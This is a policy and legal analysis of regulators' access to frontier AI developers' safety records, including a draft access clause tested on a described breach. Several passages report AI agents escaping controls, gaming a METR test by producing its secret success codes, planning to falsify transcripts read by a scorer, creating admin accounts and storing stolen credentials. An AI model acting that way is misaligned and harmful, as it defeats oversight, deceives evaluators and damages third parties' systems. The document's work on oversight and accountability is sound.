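Most people will never read a system log, but they benefit when experts with no stake in a company can check its claims. Drug regulation has the most developed system for publishing the evidence behind companies' claims. Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published clinical reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a medicine, although it suspended most of this work for several years after moving from London to Amsterdam.

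Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and academic and other non-commercial researchers can download them. Companies remove details that could identify patients. They can also propose cuts to protect commercial secrets, but must justify each one to the agency. In the first year the agency published about 1.3 million pages, and roughly 0.01 percent of them had cuts for commercial reasons. Users downloaded documents about 80,000 times.

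Reports of this kind can change what experts believe about a drug. Before the system began, independent researchers had spent years trying to get the full trial reports on Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Roche, the manufacturer, disputed their methods, but both sides had access to the same documents.

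An AI regulator could publish investigation reports and safety reviews under similar rules. Those rules would suit raw transcripts less well, because transcripts are far longer and more likely to contain an attack that still works. Illinois's law makes too little public. The state's first public report on incidents is not due until January 2029, and it may include only anonymised, aggregated information.

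### Confidentiality and sharing between authorities

Developers will want legal assurance that officials will keep their records confidential. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. These rules limit the damage from a leak, but a regulator that deletes the logs of one AI system's escape cannot compare them with logs of a later one. Regulators should therefore keep at least a description of each record and require the developer to preserve the original.

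California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and certain employees' reports from the state's public-records law. The exemption probably encourages developers to write more candidly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the regulator's work. A journalist might not be able to find out whether California's Office of Emergency Services received a warning and ignored it. Publishing the date of each report and the developer's name would solve much of this problem, and an official could delay publication if it would alert an attacker.

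These exemptions also cover only the documents the law names. If California gave Cal OES the power to compel logs and tickets, the legislature would need to exempt those too, or officials would have to rely on more general exceptions.

The same breach can concern several authorities, and each may hold a different part of the evidence. Illinois lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an agreement, Cal OES would probably have to ask OpenAI for what it had told the AI Office.

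### Records that could help attackers

A collection of records about how AI models escape would help someone planning an attack, and possibly the models themselves. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a developer's safeguards could help both adversaries and misaligned models evade them. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents read what people publish. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success in their test, and that their messages cited the public paper describing the test. They also concluded from the paper that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them.

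Storing records with the government does not fully protect them. In January 2024 hackers broke into a US government system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The government found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but could not rule out that they had gained access to it. A central archive of every frontier developer's security failures would be at least as attractive to hackers.

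Secrecy also carries risks, because outsiders find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could then fix before an attacker or a model used them. Denying all outsiders access would protect a company from a careless reader but leave more of these weaknesses in place.

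The most dangerous files can stay at the developer, in a secure room where officials and investigators read them on machines with no internet connection. The regulator should still be able to take a copy when it suspects tampering or needs evidence for a case. Otherwise, it could keep only a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An official who returned a year later could recalculate the code to check whether the file had changed, so the regulator would not need to store the dangerous material itself.

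Redaction works best when the law lists the permitted reasons and someone other than the developer checks that they apply. Illinois allows developers to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The categories are reasonable, but developers could use "public safety" to justify removing almost any embarrassing passage about a dangerous model. The medicines agency's practice of reviewing each commercial redaction would be harder to abuse.

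Some information is dangerous to publish only for a limited time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive information about their internal models to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. Officials could likewise withhold the details of a software flaw until the affected companies have repaired it. They should set a date for reviewing that decision, because a developer that controlled both the repair and the release could keep a report secret by leaving the repair unfinished.

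## A draft access clause tested on a real incident

On November 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws. The proposals listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development and state power to order an emergency shutdown. They do not include a right to see a developer's existing records. Lawmakers may soon get a chance to add one, because Newsom has suggested a special legislative session on AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

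The clause below is this reference's own illustration of what they could add. No legislature has proposed it, and a real bill would also need penalties and an appeals procedure.

> **Access to safety records**
>
> 1. *Duty.* A frontier developer must give the Authority any safety record that the Authority requests in writing. The request must describe the records by subject, event or period, but need not name them.
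>
> 2. *Meaning.* A safety record is information in any form about (a) what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work; (b) an event in which a model caused harm or escaped a control, or could have; or (c) what the developer's staff or advisers knew, advised or decided about (a) or (b). It includes underlying data, drafts, abandoned work and results that anyone judged invalid or unimportant. It includes customers' conversations only if they relate to an event under (b).
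>
> 3. *Author and holder.* The duty covers every record, whoever wrote it, that the developer holds or has a right to obtain, including from a contractor or law firm.
>
> 4. *Labels.* A record's title, marking, severity grade, stated purpose or filing location does not affect the duty.
>
> 5. *Legal advice.* Despite any other rule of privilege, the developer may withhold only the parts of a record that reveal a confidential request for legal advice, the advice itself or a lawyer's opinions about litigation. Findings on how an event happened, and proposed repairs, are not legal advice, whoever commissioned them. If a fact about a model or event appears only in a withheld part, the developer must state that fact separately. Within 21 days it must list each withheld part by author, recipients, date and subject. An independent reviewer may read any withheld part and decide whether the developer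 may withhold it.
>
> 6. *No waiver.* Giving a record to the Authority or the reviewer does not waive privilege or trade-secret protection against anyone else.
>
> 7. *Preservation.* The developer must keep safety records for five years. When it learns of an event under 2(b), or receives a notice from the Authority, it must stop deleting related records until the Authority allows it to resume.
>
> 8. *Certification.* With each response, a senior executive must certify which teams, systems and contractors the developer searched, how it searched them, and what it knows it has lost or withheld.
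>
> 9. *Readers.* The Authority may read every record it receives. It may give investigators and auditors the records they need for their task, injured parties the records about the harm to them, and approved researchers redacted copies. It may publish its findings, but not trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.
>
> 10. *Review.* Before any penalty applies, the developer may ask the independent reviewer to narrow or cancel a request. It must preserve the records until the reviewer decides.

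### How the parts work

Part 2 defines records by their content, drawing on the rules for chemicals, workplaces, cars and medical devices. Paragraph (c) goes further than those rules because it covers what people knew and decided as well as what the model did. It includes committee minutes and an engineer's note on why she closed an alert. This paragraph is also the most likely to make staff record less, so a legislature that adopts it should protect individual engineers as aviation law protects pilots.

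Without the sentence on customers' conversations, the developer would have to keep billions of private chats for five years, because a literal reading of the clause would count every chat as information about how a model behaves.

Part 3 has a gap. A developer could sign a contract under which the testing firm keeps the logs and the developer has no right to them. The law could close this gap by requiring every testing contract to give the developer a right to the logs.

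Part 4 removes most of the effect of reclassification, but purpose still matters under part 5, because a lawyer's opinion stays private while an engineer's identical opinion does not. Part 5 expressly overrides privilege because it removes some protection developers now have, especially for forensic reports their lawyers commissioned. The separate statement of facts lets the Authority learn what the alert showed while an engineer's email to a lawyer stays confidential.

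A state's version of part 6 would not always bind federal courts. Courts are generally more forgiving when a company objected and was compelled to hand over the document, so developers would probably object routinely.

The five-year period in part 7 matches what the Institute for Law & AI proposed for evidence of an incident. The clause applies it to all safety records because a developer often can't tell which test will matter later.

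### Three laws applied to the Hugging Face records

The table compares what an authority could have obtained under different laws after the Hugging Face breach. The report-only law is modelled on California's SB 53, and its entries apply only if the breach was reportable, which is doubtful. The second law is hypothetical and lists four types of document: final evaluation reports, incident reports, root cause analyses and risk committee minutes.

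| Record | Report-only law | Law that lists documents | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs | At most a sentence on what the agents did | Nothing | Everything from a chosen period that survives |
| Monitoring alerts | Nothing | Nothing | The alerts, tickets and closing notes of June 27 and July 5 |
| Post-incident analysis | A short, plain statement | The final analysis, unless privileged | The analysis, its working versions and the technical findings of experts whom lawyers hired |
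| Committee minutes | Nothing | The minutes, without legal advice | The minutes, briefing papers and messages about decisions, without legal advice |
| Communications drafts | Nothing | Nothing | The drafts and the chronology behind them |
| Files of outsiders | Nothing | Nothing | METR's private report, and any contractor's files that OpenAI has a right to obtain |

An authority using the clause would gain most from the transcripts. METR's investigation covered the period from June 26, but according to OpenAI's technical report, agents wrote the first file to the shared software on April 20 and the first message on an improvised board on May 12. The authority could ask for everything from April onwards. Some of it may still exist, because OpenAI wrote that when it took the compromised software offline on July 5, it "preserved its storage".

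Preserving evidence can interfere with an emergency response. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories, and wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised. Part 7 would have required them to copy the evidence first. That is usually possible, but an authority shouldn't punish a developer for disconnecting a machine during an attack.

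The communications row matters because the first detailed public timeline came from a conference talk. OpenAI gave a last-minute presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, on August 5. Willison (2026) used the video to write out the sequence of events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, three weeks before the technical report came out. Under the clause, the Authority could have obtained the slides, the speakers' notes and any chronology drafted before the July 21 announcement.

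Part 3 does not cover companies whose services the agents used in the attack but which were not working for OpenAI. The agents used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, to launch parts of the attack, and stored stolen credentials in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Both companies hold their own logs, so the Authority would have to ask them separately.

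The clause also covers information about a model but does not let anyone run the model. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs both kinds of access, as well as interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The same breach with different labels

In a hypothetical version of the incident, three facts are different. Outside counsel commissions the only analysis of the breach. The risk committee records the event as a "test-environment fault". The only full timeline is in a draft press statement that the company never issues.

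A company could do all of this in good faith. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and a committee looking at a test that went wrong might well call it a fault.

Under the report-only law, the developer concludes that a fault is not an incident and files no report, so the Authority may never learn about it.

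The law that lists documents does a little better. The developer has no incident report, because it decided there was no incident. It has a root cause analysis but claims privilege over it, and the press draft is not on the list. The Authority does receive the committee's minutes, but their line about a test-environment fault would probably persuade most officials to look no further.

Under the model clause, the committee's grade has no effect, so the Authority can ask for the logs and briefing papers behind the grade. The press draft counts as a safety record because of what it describes. The developer must also hand over what the lawyers' experts found about the cause and the repairs, but it can withhold the advice on liability if it lists that advice as withheld. The Authority gets nearly the same evidence as it would have without the relabelling.

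All of this depends on the Authority asking. The clause does not require developers to report events, so it has to work alongside a reporting duty triggered by observable facts, such as a model getting past a network control. The Authority could also use part 1 to request a quarterly list of security alerts and stopped test runs, with the reasons staff gave for closing them. The June 27 alert would have been on such a list, but the list might have arrived after the breach. OpenAI's own staff had also misjudged the alert, so an official with less context might have done the same.

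### What nobody wrote down

The clause's worst weakness is that it does not cover oral briefings. OpenAI wrote that teams across the company "reported regularly" to executives during the response, but did not say how much of this was in writing. If forensic experts present their findings in a meeting and leave no slides behind, the Authority has no record to request. Part 5 does not help, because the duty to state facts separately applies only to facts in a withheld document. The clause would also give developers' lawyers one more reason to ask experts not to write a report.

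Requiring developers to record the causes of escapes and the reasons for closing alerts would help, as would letting officials question people under oath, but neither fully replaces a document made at the time. Developers may write only "reviewed, no action needed" in the required entries, and an engineer questioned six months later may have forgotten what she said on a call.

Disputes over privilege would continue too. The lawyers' expert might write, "The sandbox lacked the network check that the company promised in its published safety framework." That sentence would be a finding because it explains how the model got out. It would also imply that the company broke its own framework, for which a large developer can be fined in California. The developer would withhold the sentence, and the reviewer would have to decide whether that was allowed.

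A legislature could settle these cases in advance by treating a mixed sentence as a finding. Lawyers would then tell experts to keep legal comparisons out of technical reports, which would be good as long as the technical part stayed complete. A report in which every paragraph is mixed would be harder to handle. The reviewer might need weeks to separate the technical and legal parts, and the developer could then go to court. The Authority could start work with the logs and tickets in the meantime, but it would not have the experts' explanation when it most needed it.

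### Limits on official demands

Developers in the United States could object that the clause lets officials search their files without suspecting wrongdoing. The Supreme Court largely answered this objection in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and later demanded reports showing they had obeyed. The Court upheld the demand. It said an agency may seek information even out of "official curiosity", as long as the agency has legal authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

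A request for every sandbox test in June that ended without a score would probably meet these conditions. A request for "all safety records" might be too indefinite, which is one reason for the second sentence of part 1.

The reason for part 10 is a later case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The ruling left the duty to keep the register in place, so it doesn't threaten the preservation rule in part 7. The Court also said that police who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

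Some industries are so closely regulated that inspectors can usually skip prior review. The Court said it had recognised only four, including mining and gun dealing, and refused to add hotels. An AI law should not rely on the Court adding AI development to that list. Prior review delays access, but the legislature could limit the delay by giving the reviewer ten days to decide.

### Compelled speech

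The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and it has already weakened two California disclosure laws. One required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The state agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a law requiring online services to assess whether their content might harm children. The services had to give these assessments to the attorney general on request, but the assessments were not for publication.

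Under the second case, confidentiality alone won't protect an access law. But the court was mainly worried that the state was making companies give opinions on controversial speech. The model clause requires access to existing files about what a piece of software did. It also requires some new documents (the certificate, the list of withheld items and the separate statements of fact), but these are factual and of a kind that courts routinely order in lawsuits.

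This objection is stronger against publication. Part 9 lets the Authority publish findings in its own words, so the developer doesn't have to say anything in public. California's legislature made a similar choice in SB 53. It dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and required confidential summaries for the state instead, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

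The most relevant recent ruling on an AI disclosure law has favoured the state so far. AB 2013, another California law, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the information could help people decide whether to trust a model, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. The lawsuit continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that Bernal held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not declare the law constitutional.

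### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. The case concerned data that Monsanto had given the EPA to sell pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. The Court held that publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto could not claim compensation for data submitted before or after, because it had no such guarantee. The Court also declined to block the pesticide law, since a company that lost a secret could sue for payment.

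A legislature should therefore say from the beginning what the Authority may release. If part 9 promised complete secrecy and a later legislature opened the archive to researchers, developers would have a good claim that the earlier files should stay secret.

Developers could argue that they received nothing in return for disclosure. Under the later pesticide rules, a company gave up secrecy in exchange for permission to sell its product, but the state AI laws don't license anything. Developers could also cite a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. That precedent would matter if the Authority published a developer's training methods, but much less if it inspected them confidentially, because inspection would leave the secret's commercial value mostly intact.

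xAI made the same kind of claim against AB 2013, and Bernal found it unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes. Tech Newsday reports that xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were any more sensitive than its competitors'. A developer resisting the model clause could be more specific, for instance by pointing to the passages of a transcript that reveal how it rewards a model in training. The Authority could still read those passages, but it would have to remove them from anything it gave to researchers or the public.

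### Federal law against state law

A state that passed this clause could also expect a challenge from the federal government. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. Neither document is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that presidents and agencies can't cancel state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court settled the question in Colorado, because the state replaced its law before a court ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

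Congress is the more serious threat because it clearly can override state law. The federal FRONTIER bill's override of state rules does not obviously cover a right to inspect existing records, but a developer would certainly argue that this right is a form of risk transparency, which the bill does cover. On November 19 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws. She has not released the full text, and someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. The model clause should qualify easily because the bill as introduced includes no right to existing records.

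Supporters of the clause might do better to put it in the federal bill, because Congress, unlike a state, could make part 6 binding on federal courts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto.

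### The cost to smaller developers

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. At a panel in December, he argued that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what one clause on records would cost.

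The clause applies only to frontier developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, so it can afford to store its test logs. California's legislators also worried about start-ups. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer in an early version of SB 53, and the final law uses $500 million.

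An access law could use the same threshold to lighten some duties for smaller developers, for example with longer deadlines or a simpler certificate. It shouldn't exempt them from keeping records, because a model can break into someone else's servers regardless of its developer's revenue.

Lawyers' time may be the largest expense. Someone has to read each document and separate the legal advice from the findings, and a company with 50 employees may not have a lawyer on staff. Under part 6, it could send the whole document to the independent reviewer and let the reviewer do this. Sending it would not waive privilege, at least in state court.
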